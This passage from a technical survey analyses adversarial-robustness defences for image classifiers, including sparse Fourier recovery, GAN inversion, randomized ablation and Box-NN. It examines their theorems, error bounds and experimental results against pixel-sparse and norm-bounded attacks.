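A classifier can give the right label without exact recovery. Suppose the clean image is G(z₀) and the attacker changes at most l pixels. The search returns a code ẑ with the fewest mismatches, so G(ẑ) has no more mismatches with the input than G(z₀) does, which is at most l. The two generated images then differ from each other in at most 2l pixels. If every range image with a different label differs from G(z₀) in at least d pixels, the label is safe whenever

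l < d/2.

Suppose a clean image of a 3 differs in d = 60 pixels from the nearest range image that the classifier labels 8. The defence then tolerates 29 corrupted pixels. With 30, an attacker can force a tie by copying half of the differing pixels from the 8, and with 31 the corrupted image differs from the 8 in fewer pixels than from the 3. This version of the result does not need random weights, independent rows or a unique code, since it doesn't matter if the search confuses two versions of the same digit.

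If the clean image is only near the generator's range, the search needs a tolerance τ and counts only pixels that are off by more than τ. Suppose the clean image matches G(z₀) to within τ in all but p pixels. After l pixels are corrupted, the returned image differs from G(z₀) by more than 2τ in at most 2(l + p) pixels. If every differently labelled range image differs from G(z₀) by more than 2τ in at least d pixels, the limit becomes l < d/2 − p. With d = 60 and p = 5, the defence tolerates 24 corrupted pixels. This limit has the same form as m/2 − η for ℓ2 projection, where m was the margin, but uses pixel counts instead of distances.

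The tolerance also brings back the problem of connected ranges. Two images on either side of a decision boundary can differ in nearly every pixel, even if each difference is only a billionth. They are far apart by an exact count of differing pixels, but d = 0 once differences below 2τ are ignored. As with the ℓ2 margin, the guarantee can then hold only for digits well inside their class.

A defender can use the same argument to check a received image. Suppose the clean image lies exactly in the generator's range, the attacker changes at most l pixels, and the search finds a code ẑ whose image G(ẑ) differs from the input in c pixels. The clean image then differs from G(ẑ) in at most l + c pixels. If every range image with another label differs from G(ẑ) in at least d pixels, and l + c < d, the clean image must have the same label as G(ẑ). With d = 60 and c = 12, this guarantee holds against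 attackers who change up to 47 pixels. An attacker can lower that limit by making c larger. The check works even if the search misses the best code, because the defender measures c directly.

The defender still needs a proven lower bound on d, which requires verifying the generator and classifier together, as for the ℓ2 margin.

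## Sparse Fourier defences, their theorems and their tests

The theorems about corrupted pixels assume a neural generator with random weights, which no trained generator has. A much simpler generator avoids this problem by building each image from a few cosine waves. The waves are fixed and need no training, so we can easily put real image sizes into the recovery theorem and calculate how many corrupted pixels it covers.

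### An image as a sum of a few waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents a 28 × 28 image as a weighted sum of 784 fixed patterns, which range from uniform grey to roughly a fine checkerboard. The transform preserves ℓ2 length, so an error in the weights is the same size as the resulting error in the image. Most weights of a natural image are small, and JPEG compression relies on this. Keeping only the k largest weights gives a generative model whose latent code lists k patterns and their weights. The representation error η is then the ℓ2 length of the discarded weights.

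A corrupted pixel behaves in the opposite way. A single white pixel on a black background spreads thinly over hundreds of patterns, with no weight above about 0.07. Conversely, an image made from a few patterns cannot concentrate in a few pixels. Suppose no entry of the transform's matrix exceeds √(c/n), where n is the number of pixels. Then any t pixels hold at most a share

μ² = ckt/n

of the squared length of an image with k patterns. The constant c is 1 for the Fourier transform and about 4 for the two-dimensional DCT. When μ is small, a sum of k waves looks nothing like a change to t pixels, and an algorithm can separate the two however large the change is.

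### Iterative hard thresholding

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, built a defence on this idea. They train the classifier on images reduced to their k largest weights. For each input, an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding (IHT) estimates both the weights and the corruption, starting from zero for each. Every round has two steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the corruption from the input, transform the result and keep the k largest weights.
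2. Subtract the image built from the previous weights from the input, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the corruption.

For example, an attacker might raise one pixel to 1 in a uniform image of 100 pixels with value 0.2. With k = 1 and t = 1, the algorithm's successive estimates of the uniform value are 0.208, 0.198, 0.20008 and 0.19998. The estimate soon settles at 0.2, and it would also settle there if the attacker had raised the pixel to 1,000.

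The recovery theorem compares the output with the clean image's k largest weights. After enough rounds, the ℓ2 error is at most a constant times √(kt/n)·η. The size of the corruption affects only the number of rounds needed. The proof first shows that μ is small enough for the waves and the corruption to be nearly perpendicular. It then applies a known result about IHT to show that the error halves each round until it reaches a floor proportional to η.

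Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) pointed out in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* that the theorem as printed omits a condition its proof needs, that t be at most a constant times n/k. The proof's last step also fails when two weights nearly tie. For example, if k = 1 and the two largest weights are 5 and 4.99, a tiny error can swap their order. The algorithm then keeps the wrong pattern, producing an error of about 5 in each of the two weights. The factor √(kt/n) is therefore not guaranteed in general, but a weaker bound proportional to η still holds.

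### Putting in real image sizes

Dhaliwal and Hambrook worked out the constants for such a bound. If 27ckt < n, the ℓ2 error is eventually at most τη, where

τ = √3 · √(1 + 2μ) / (1 − √27 · μ).

Bafna and colleagues used k = 40 for MNIST, where n = 784. Even with c = 1, the left side of the condition is 1,080 for a single corrupted pixel, so the theorem covers no corrupted pixels. With the two-dimensional DCT, the image would need about 4,300 pixels for the theorem to cover one corrupted pixel, and about 130,000 for it to cover 30.

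Larger images meet the condition more easily, but the bound is still too loose to use. If 40 patterns hold 95% of the squared length of a 224 × 224 greyscale photograph with an ℓ2 length of 100, η is about 22. For five corrupted pixels, τ is about 5.6, so the bound allows the recovered image to be up to 126 away from the 40-pattern version of the photograph. An entirely black image would satisfy it. By comparison, shifting every pixel by one 8-bit step, which can be enough to fool an undefended network, has an ℓ2 size of 0.88.

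A sharper proof could not give a guarantee for the MNIST case, because some images made from few DCT patterns differ in very few pixels. For example, rows 1 and 28 of a 28 × 28 grid meet columns 4, 11, 18 and 25 at eight pixels. An image with the same nonzero value at these pixels and zero elsewhere has only 56 nonzero DCT weights. If one image has 28 of those weights and a second has the other 28 with their signs reversed, the two images differ in exactly those eight pixels. An attacker who changes four of them can produce an input that could equally well have come from either image.

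Therefore, no method can guarantee recovery of every image with k = 40 when four pixels are corrupted. The counting argument used for neural generators shows that an ideal search can always correct one corrupted pixel, so the largest number that can be guaranteed is between one and three. Real digits do not look like these patterns and may tolerate more corrupted pixels, but proving this would require assuming more about digits than that their weights are sparse.

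### Accuracy against attacks on the bare network

Bafna and colleagues tested far beyond these limits. One of their attacks was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose the most influential pixels.

| Pixels JSMA may change | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, after recovery | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
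| 10 | 83.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| 30 | 41.0% | 86.1% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| 55 | 31.1% | 77.7% | 16.5% | 80.2% |

The Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack, which searches for the smallest set of pixel changes that alters the label, reduced accuracy to zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Recovery raised it to 72.8% and 85.7% respectively. The test gave the defence the number of pixels the attacker had changed in each image, which a deployed system would not have.

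Bafna and colleagues also tested a printed-sticker attack, a round patch about 80 pixels wide that makes classifiers label the image a toaster. The patch covers a tenth of a 224 × 224 photograph, too much for IHT to correct, so they tried each possible patch position and kept the reconstruction that was sparsest in frequency. On 700 ImageNet photographs, the patch cut accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the defence raised it to 59.7%.

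All these attacks targeted the network without the recovery step. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might remain near the recovered image and that an attacker might aim for them. They thought this would be difficult because they considered the defence non-differentiable, and they suggested starting IHT from random values to make it harder still. But their own theorem implies that IHT converges to the same answer from any start when the image has exactly k nonzero weights, so for such an image a random start would not make the result random.

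### Compressive Recovery Defense

Dhaliwal and Hambrook named the general scheme Compressive Recovery Defense and extended it to ℓ2 attacks, using basis pursuit, and to ℓ∞ attacks, using the Dantzig selector. Basis pursuit looks for the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the input to within a set ℓ2 distance. The Dantzig selector minimises the same sum but limits the largest single discrepancy among the weights. Dhaliwal and Hambrook also limited the discrepancy at each pixel.

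In each row of the table, ε is the size of the perturbation in the measure named there, except in the second row, where ε is the ℓ2 size. The largest DCT weight of the perturbation is b.

| Perturbation | Algorithm | Bound on ℓ2 error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most t pixels | IHT | τη | 27ckt < n |
| At most t pixels | IHT | 2(η + ε)/(1 − √8 · μ) | 8ckt < n |
| At most t pixels | Basis pursuit | A multiple of η that grows at least as fast as √(k + t) | μ < 1, plus a further limit on k and t |
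| ℓ2 size ε | Basis pursuit | 6ε | Exactly k-sparse image |
| ℓ∞ size ε | Dantzig selector | 6√k · b | Exactly k-sparse image |

The second row covers up to two corrupted pixels on MNIST with k = 40 and c = 1, but only because its error bound depends on the perturbation. For one pixel flipped from black to white, this upper bound is at least 5.5, while leaving the image unchanged gives an error of 1.

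The ℓ2 bound has the same weakness. The received image is already within ε of the clean one, so a guarantee of 6ε is weaker than the bound with no defence. It is also looser than necessary, since the triangle inequality gives 2ε, as it does for projection.

The ℓ∞ bound is looser still. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by 0.15 in the same direction creates a single weight of 4.2. With k = 40, the bound is about 159, but two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart. The added pixel limit is tighter, since it keeps every pixel within 0.3 of its clean value and the total ℓ2 error below 8.4.

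Dhaliwal and Hambrook measured how far actual errors fell below the bounds. They kept four weights per MNIST digit and corrupted up to three random pixels by random amounts. The average ℓ2 error was 0.19, and the average bound was about 10.2. A typical digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a defence that returned an all-black image would usually have met the bound too. They attribute the gap to the transform behaving better on most images than in the worst case. That is plausible for random corruption, but an attacker looks for the worst case.

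Accuracy improved under every attack they tried. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images and then after recovery.

| Attack | Recovery | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | IHT | 0.0% → 71.8% | Not tested |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | IHT | 8.7% → 83.0% | 0.9% → 84.2% |
| JSMA | IHT | 2.7% → 63.2% | 56.5% → 90.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | Basis pursuit | 8.7% → 72.3% | 0.9% → 92.4% |
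| Iterated fast gradient sign | Dantzig selector | 7.4% → 49.4% | 4.9% → 74.7% |

Only the one-pixel test was meant to satisfy the ℓ0 theorems. To meet their condition, Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs to 125 × 125 before the attack and kept 275 weights per colour channel. The condition then holds for the Fourier transform, but not for a two-dimensional DCT with c = 4. It also requires the attack to come after the enlargement, because changing one pixel of the original photograph would change about 15 pixels of the enlarged one.

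They argued that reverse-engineering their recovery algorithms appeared "non-trivial", but they didn't test any attack that tried to do so. In *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) later removed the need to know the attack type in advance by scoring several recovery algorithms and choosing among them. The error bounds in this paper still grow with the size of the perturbation.

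### Attacking the recovery step as well

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences, including the sparse Fourier defence of Bafna and colleagues. They were suspicious of this defence's results from the start because it appeared to keep over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, while earlier work had found that 25 changes can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

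Using the original code as a guide, they rewrote IHT in a form that software can differentiate automatically, placed it in front of the classifier and ran the existing Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack on the combination. This attack repeatedly looks for an adversarial image and returns the least useful pixels to their original values. The recovery step turned out to be differentiable, because keeping the largest entries passes the gradient through those entries and blocks it elsewhere. They therefore did not need the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on Defense-GAN. The gradient can grow at most in proportion to the number of IHT rounds, whereas in Defense-GAN's search it can grow exponentially.

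The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended model, so the defence added no measurable robustness, although the two figures come from different networks. Tramèr and colleagues don't report the remaining accuracy, but the median implies that it would be about 50% or lower against an attacker allowed to change 15 pixels. Bafna and colleagues had reported 93.5% against the JSMA attack with the same limit.

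The theorem is still true, since it does not cover 15 corrupted pixels when k = 40. Even where its condition holds, it bounds only the distance between the recovered image and the clean image's k-pattern version. Like any recovery guarantee, it does not cover the classifier. If a real image has many moderate weights, η is large and the distance grows with it. The extension to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was not among the thirteen defences, so its accuracy figures still come from attacks that ignored the recovery step.

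### Certificates without recovery

Other methods certify the label without reconstructing the clean image. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) adapted randomized smoothing to attacks that change only a few pixels. Their method classifies many copies of the input, each with most pixels hidden at random, and returns the most common label.

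Suppose each copy of an MNIST digit shows 45 of its 784 pixels. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 38% of the copies show at least one of them, and only those copies' votes can change. A label with more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whatever values the attacker chooses. If the attacker changes twelve pixels, more than half of the votes can change, so this rule cannot certify any label.

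Half of the MNIST test images had certificates for at least 8 changed pixels, and half of the ImageNet images for at least 16. The corresponding figures for an earlier method that used random noise were 4 and 1. Under attack, the median MNIST image withstood 31 changed pixels, but this may partly reflect weak attacks, since 25 changes can alter how people read a digit. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extended the method to certify that a label stays among the k most likely, and proved that its bound could hardly be improved without more information about the underlying classifier.

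Hammoudeh and Lowd instead divide the pixels into separate groups and have a classifier cast one vote per group. Each changed pixel can alter only one vote, so the certificate needs no random sampling.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier that does not use voting. It learns a set of boxes, each with a label and an allowed range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1. So if the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, changing fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels cannot change the label.

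Pal and colleagues compared the number of pixels for which at least half of the test images were both correctly labelled and certified:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | 8 | 16 |
| Randomized ablation, tighter analysis | 10 | – |
| Separate pixel groups, simple vote | 9 | – |
| Separate pixel groups, improved vote | 12 | – |
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |

The ablation certificates have a 5% chance of error, while the other three methods are deterministic. Box-NN's lead comes with some loss of clean accuracy, and Pal and colleagues found it hard to train on more complicated images. They also proved that a classifier can resist changes to a few pixels only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a small part of the space of all images. This requirement is weak for small attacks. For 13 pixels out of 784, the exponential factor in their limit on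 that part's volume is 0.81.

Exact verifiers can certify an ordinary trained network without a special voting scheme. Fast verifiers work with convex sets, but the set of images that differ from the original in at most t pixels is not convex. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) found the smallest convex set that contains these images and a quick way to compute bounds over it. If three pixels can raise a score by 5, 1 and 1 and the attacker may change two, their bound is 6, compared with 7 from letting all three pixels change and 10 from doubling the largest effect. The tighter bound made the leading exact verifier for such attacks 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

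### Stronger sparse attacks

Attacks that change only a few pixels have also improved since the evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) represents the perturbation as the product of an array of pixel values and a mask that selects which pixels to change. Gradient steps update the values and a continuous score for each pixel, and the mask keeps the highest-scoring pixels. If the mask stops changing before the attack has succeeded, the attack resets the scores to random values.

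Sparse-PGD reduced a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to zero by changing 20 pixels per image. The most robust network in the study, which was trained on examples generated by Sparse-PGD, kept at least 81.7% accuracy under each version of that attack, but only 61.8% under Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. All the attacks together reduced its accuracy to 61.7%, so testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by 20 points. A network trained on an older sparse attack kept 61.1% accuracy under that attack, but only 4.5% under all the attacks together.

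*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains that gradients mislead here because they predict the effect of small changes, while a sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white. Sparse-PGD moves to each new candidate even when the prediction was wrong. The paper's attack uses gradients only to suggest which pixels to swap, and accepts a swap only if the measured loss improves. In 17 of 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it reduced robust accuracy to within one point of the combined attack's result or lower, using less than half of the combination's maximum computation.

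## Recovering the image and the attack together by GAN inversion

Sparse Fourier defences can separate an image from its corruption because a sum of a few waves looks nothing like a change to a few pixels. Most gradient attacks change every pixel, so separating them from the image requires another description of the perturbation. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp Attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) attack the defender's own training images, store the resulting perturbations, and assume that any new perturbation is a combination of stored ones. They aim to recover the clean image and identify the type of attack.

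### Subspaces for images and attacks

The model writes an attacked image as

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

The columns of the matrix D_s are training images, with one block of columns per class. The columns of D_a are the stored perturbations, with one block for each pair of class and attack type. The attack types are ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (which limits the sum of the absolute changes), so MNIST has 10 image blocks and 30 attack blocks. An attacked image of a 3 should need only two blocks, such as the block of 3s and the block of ℓ2 attacks on 3s.

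To find a solution with few blocks, the method minimises the total length of the coefficients, block by block:

Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂, subject to x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

This penalty pushes most blocks to exactly zero. In practice, the algorithm allows a small misfit. It then picks the class whose image block best fits the input after the estimated attack is removed, and picks the attack type in a similar way. The cleaned image is the part of the sum that comes from the chosen image block.

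The attack model relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each one. All loss gradients in a region therefore lie in a space with at most one dimension per class. If enough training images of the right class fall in the same region, the gradient at a new image there is a linear combination of theirs. This argument works well for a single ℓ2 step, which is proportional to the gradient. It is less convincing for ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the gradient's signs, because taking signs does not preserve linear combinations.

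Thaker and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct class and attack type under a condition on angles. The columns of the two correct blocks must cover their joint subspace densely, and all other columns must point well away from it. The guarantee applies directly to the predicted label because the method chooses the class without a separate classifier. The attack can be any size, but its direction is restricted because the perturbation must lie in the span of a single attack block. A block of 200 perturbations spans at most 200 of MNIST's 784 dimensions.

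Faces photographed under changing light suit the subspace model well. On a set of 38 people's faces, the three attack types reduced an undefended network's accuracy to between 4% and 54%, and the method restored it to 96% or 97%. Without the attack blocks, accuracy was 51% to 81%. The method identified the attack type correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Replacing the image subspaces with a generator

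Images of one digit do not form a flat subspace, and photographs of one kind of object are further from doing so. In *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) therefore replaced D_s c_s with the output of a GAN and kept the attack blocks. The new objective is to minimise

‖x′ − G(z) − D_a c‖₂² + λ Σᵢⱼ ‖c[i][j]‖₂

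over the latent code z and the attack coefficients c. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Run Defense-GAN on x′ to get a starting code.
2. Take a gradient step on z that brings G(z) closer to x′ − D_a c, the input minus the estimated perturbation.
3. Take a gradient step on c that brings D_a c closer to x′ − G(z). Then shorten every block of c, setting the shortest ones to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times in the experiments.

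G(z) is the cleaned image, and the original classifier labels it. The reported attack type is the one whose block leaves the smallest remaining error.

### The convergence theorem and its error bound

The main theorem covers the objective without the penalty, so λ = 0. It assumes that the input has an exact fit x′ = G(z*) + D_a c* and that the generator's activation functions are smooth. Let the curvature of the loss range from −κ to ρ, and let α be the step size. Each step then multiplies the squared error ‖z − z*‖₂² + ‖c − c*‖₂² by at most

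1 − 4α²μ²(3/4 − αρ/2) + 4ακ.

If this factor is below 1, the error shrinks geometrically (linear convergence). A step size that achieves this exists only if μ is greater than about 1.89√(ρκ).

The constant μ comes from the local error bound condition, which requires the length of the gradient to be at least μ times the distance to (z*, c*) at every point the search visits. The search therefore cannot reach a flat spot while it is still far from (z*, c*).

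For example, suppose a one-pixel generator computes G(z) = z², the input is 1, there is no attack, and z* = 1. The loss (z² − 1)² has gradient 4z(z² − 1). For positive z, the ratio of the gradient's size to the distance from z* is 4z(z + 1). This ratio is at least 3 on a path from 0.5 to 1, so the condition holds there with μ = 3. The condition fails at z = 0, where the gradient vanishes although z* is a distance of 1 away. It also fails at z = −1, where the gradient vanishes because that code also produces the correct pixel.

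Even when the condition holds, μ may be too small for the theorem to apply. On the path from 0.5 to 1, the curvature ranges from −1 to 8, so the theorem requires μ to exceed 5.3. Small gradient steps from 0.5 reach 1, but the theorem does not cover them.

Thaker and colleagues show that the condition holds for certain generators with random weights, and they leave proving it for other classes of networks to future work. They also measure μ for artificial one-layer generators, where they know the true code, and find positive values. Those generators use leaky ReLU units, which are not smooth, so the theorem does not cover them either.

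The attack blocks cause a more serious problem. With 200 perturbations for each of ten classes and three attack types, D_a has 6,000 columns, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Infinitely many choices of c therefore give the same perturbation. If the columns span the whole space of images, any generated digit fits any input exactly, because D_a c can make up the difference. The error bound can then hold only for the exact fit that the search happens to approach, and the theorem does not guarantee that this fit recovers the clean image.

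The penalty is meant to favour the right explanation, and the experiments use it. For λ > 0, a second theorem shows that the objective converges to its minimum under a related condition, but not that this minimum corresponds to the clean image, the right class or the right attack type. Replacing subspaces with a GAN made the image model more realistic, but the earlier theorem about labels no longer applies.

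### Results on three datasets

The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks. The last two columns show how often each method identified the attack type.

| Dataset and attack size | No defence | Subspaces | GAN | Attack type, subspaces | Attack type, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.03% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 92.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 2 | 44.1% | 85.3% | 89.6% | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 10 | 42.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 36.6% | 95.8% |
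| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 2% | 16% | 63% | 30% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 2 | 10% | 20% | 68% | 55% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ1 10 | 12% | 35% | 68% | 15% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 0% | 15% | 76% | 14% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.05 | 0% | 18% | 87% | 36% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 12 | 0% | 18% | 71% | 63% | 44% |

On MNIST, the GAN method barely improves label accuracy but identifies the attack much better. On the other two datasets, where the subspace model fits poorly, the GAN method greatly improves label accuracy. On clean MNIST digits, it scores 94%, compared with 99% for the undefended network.

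The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 100 images, so each could easily be off by eight percentage points. The ℓ2 attack is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than a quarter of an 8-bit step, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file could remove much of the attack.

For MNIST, the paper also lists adversarially trained networks. The best of them, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, averages 73.6% over the three attack types, compared with 84.2% for the GAN method. This comparison probably favours the GAN method, which was tested only on attacks designed for the undefended classifier. The attacks on the adversarially trained networks seem to have targeted each network directly, since the one trained on ℓ1 attacks scores 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

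The tables also leave out Defense-GAN. Since the algorithm starts from Defense-GAN's output, readers cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from modelling the attack and how much from ordinary projection.

### Attackers outside the model

Thaker and colleagues tested the subspace method on three MNIST attacks that were not used to generate its stored perturbations. Against a momentum version of the iterated gradient sign attack, modelling the perturbation raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. Against two ℓ2 attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, it lowered accuracy from about 89% to 87%. So the method can still work when the attack algorithm changes, but these attacks also targeted the undefended network.

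An attacker who knows the GAN method can ignore the stored perturbations and search for an image G(z₂) that is close to the clean one but misclassified. If the attacker submits this image, the code z₂ with c = 0 fits it perfectly and incurs no penalty, so the objective reaches its minimum of zero. Because this wrong answer is a global minimum, even a perfect search can return the wrong label and detect no attack.

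Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in ideal projection. Their misclassified images in the generator's range lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 2.1 from clean MNIST digits, close to the size of 2 tested here, although the networks differ. The attack blocks may even make attacks easier, because the submitted image no longer has to lie in the generator's range as long as a low-penalty combination of stored perturbations accounts for the difference.

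The convergence theorem describes how an algorithm fits a model to an input. It does not give defenders a radius within which the label is safe, even for attacks that follow the model. The attack type may still help defenders investigate attackers who do not know about the defence.

### When a search provably finds the code

Even without an attack to estimate, projection requires a search that could get stuck. *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) proves that for some generators there is almost nowhere this can happen. With high probability, the error ‖G(z) − G(z₀)‖₂ for an image G(z₀) has a downhill direction at every code z except those near z₀ and those near a negative multiple of z₀. At z = 0, every direction leads downhill.

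The theorem requires a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, whose weights in each layer are independent Gaussian draws. A layer with n inputs must have at least C n log n outputs, where the constant C can be huge because the required width grows as a power of the inverse of a tolerance used in the proof. For two layers, that tolerance is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if an unspecified constant equals 1.

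Scarlett and colleagues describe later work that turned this picture into an algorithm. The algorithm avoids the false solution by switching from z to −z, as Heckel and colleagues do. For an image in the range plus a sufficiently small perturbation, the final error is at most a constant times the perturbation's length. Other researchers removed the logarithm from the width requirement, allowed some layers to shrink, and extended the result to convolutional networks. All of these results still assume random weights, which a trained generator does not have. As Scarlett and colleagues point out, a network with random weights would not produce meaningful images, although some trained networks have weights with roughly Gaussian statistics.

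The layer-by-layer method of Lei and colleagues also relies on random weights when the layers are ReLU. About half of a random layer's outputs are positive, and each gives a linear equation for the layer's inputs. The method requires the layers to widen so that there are enough equations to solve. When every output may be off by up to ε, the method solves a linear programme for each layer, and the error bound can grow by a constant factor with each layer.

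Leaky ReLU units make inversion much easier when an image lies exactly in the generator's range, because each output value corresponds to one input value. Each layer can then be inverted without assuming random weights, provided that its weight matrix loses no information. But real photographs and most attacked images lie outside the range, so the defence still has to find the nearest image within it.

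Another approach adds noise to the search. Nguyen, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics*, use the update

z ← z − α∇F(z) + √(2α/β) · ξ,

where F is the squared error, ξ is a fresh Gaussian vector and β controls the amount of noise. The noise can carry the search out of a poor local minimum. They prove that the expected error becomes small after a number of steps that is polynomial in the code length and several other quantities. One of these quantities measures how easily the search passes between different parts of the code space. If high barriers separate those parts, the number of steps can still be impractical.

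Their theorem does not need random weights. It needs the clean image to lie in the range and the generator to be a near-isometry, so that for some a > 0

a‖z − z′‖₂ ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ L‖z − z′‖₂.

The constant a is the same lower bound that would convert a verified ball of codes into an ℓ2 margin. The circle generator G(z) = (sin z, cos z) violates the condition because the codes −π and π produce the same point. A trained generator violates it if distant codes produce the same image, and the guarantee weakens if their images are nearly the same.

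The theorem also assumes that the generator does not bend too sharply, and the result that establishes these conditions excludes ReLU units. Nguyen and colleagues report experimental evidence that one of the smoothness conditions holds for ReLU GANs trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, that condition allows for some error, and a large enough allowance would make it true of any smooth generator with bounded codes, so a larger allowance makes the evidence weaker.

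Latorre, Eftekhari and Cevher had already proved a guarantee for ADMM, which splits a minimisation into easier parts, under slightly stronger conditions of the same kind. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ADMM needs far fewer steps than the noisy search but is only guaranteed to reach a possibly large neighbourhood of the true image.

### Why no general method is likely

Inverting a ReLU network is hard in general because the network can encode 3-SAT, the logic problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and holds if at least one is met. The latent code has one number per variable, 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause has a ReLU unit that adds 1 for every condition that fails, subtracts 1 for every condition that is met, and then subtracts 2. If all three conditions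 fail, the unit outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Otherwise its total is negative and it outputs 0.

The next layer adds up these outputs, so the network outputs 0 exactly when the code solves the 3-SAT puzzle. Extra layers force real-valued codes to behave like 1s and −1s. A fast method for deciding whether an image lies in the range of any given ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

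Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, extended this to approximate inversion, which asks whether any range image lies within a given distance of the input. For ℓ2 distance, they encoded two other NP-complete problems, both about finding sets of nodes in a graph. They also argued that inversion takes time exponential in the code length, assuming either the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, or a stronger version of it. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis, and therefore the stronger version too, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The exponential bounds are therefore no longer supported.

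The NP-hardness result does not depend on either hypothesis. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not automatically speed up projection, because the construction turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, not the other way round.

These results concern the worst case over all networks, and a particular trained generator may be much easier to invert. In principle, a defender could project exactly by solving a simple problem on each region where the generator is linear, but the standard upper bound on the number of regions is of order w^(kd), for layers of width w, code length k and depth d. With w = 500, k = 20 and d = 3, w^(kd) is more than 10¹⁶⁰.

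Rejecting inputs far from the generator's range preserves the ℓ2 bound on wrong outputs even without an exact search. But when the search finds nothing within the threshold, the defender may be unable to tell whether the input is unnatural or the search failed, because Duman Keles and Hegde showed that deciding whether a closer range image exists is hard.

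## Classifiers built from class-conditional generative models

Most projection defences end with an ordinary classifier, and the most damaging attacks exploited that classifier's mistakes. A generative classifier removes this stage. The defender trains one generative model per class, or a single model that takes the class as an extra input, and assigns each image to the class that gives the best fit. The subspace method of Thaker and colleagues already chose the class in much the same way.

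### Why class scores can give a bound

A classifier can use a separate generator for each class and assign an image x to the class whose generator's range is closest in ℓ2 distance. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so it shrinks the gap between two distances by at most 2ε. If the closest range is at distance 4 and the next closest is at distance 6, the label cannot change for any ε below 1. Box-NN uses the same argument with pixel counts in place of ℓ2 distances.

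The defender now needs only the distances from the received image to the ranges of the different classes, and not how a separate classifier labels the generated images near the projection. Using a separate generator for each class also avoids the problem of in-between images that Jang and colleagues identified. Two ranges can still come close together, and an image near both gets a small bound or none. Computing the distances still requires an exact projection, now once per class.

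### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

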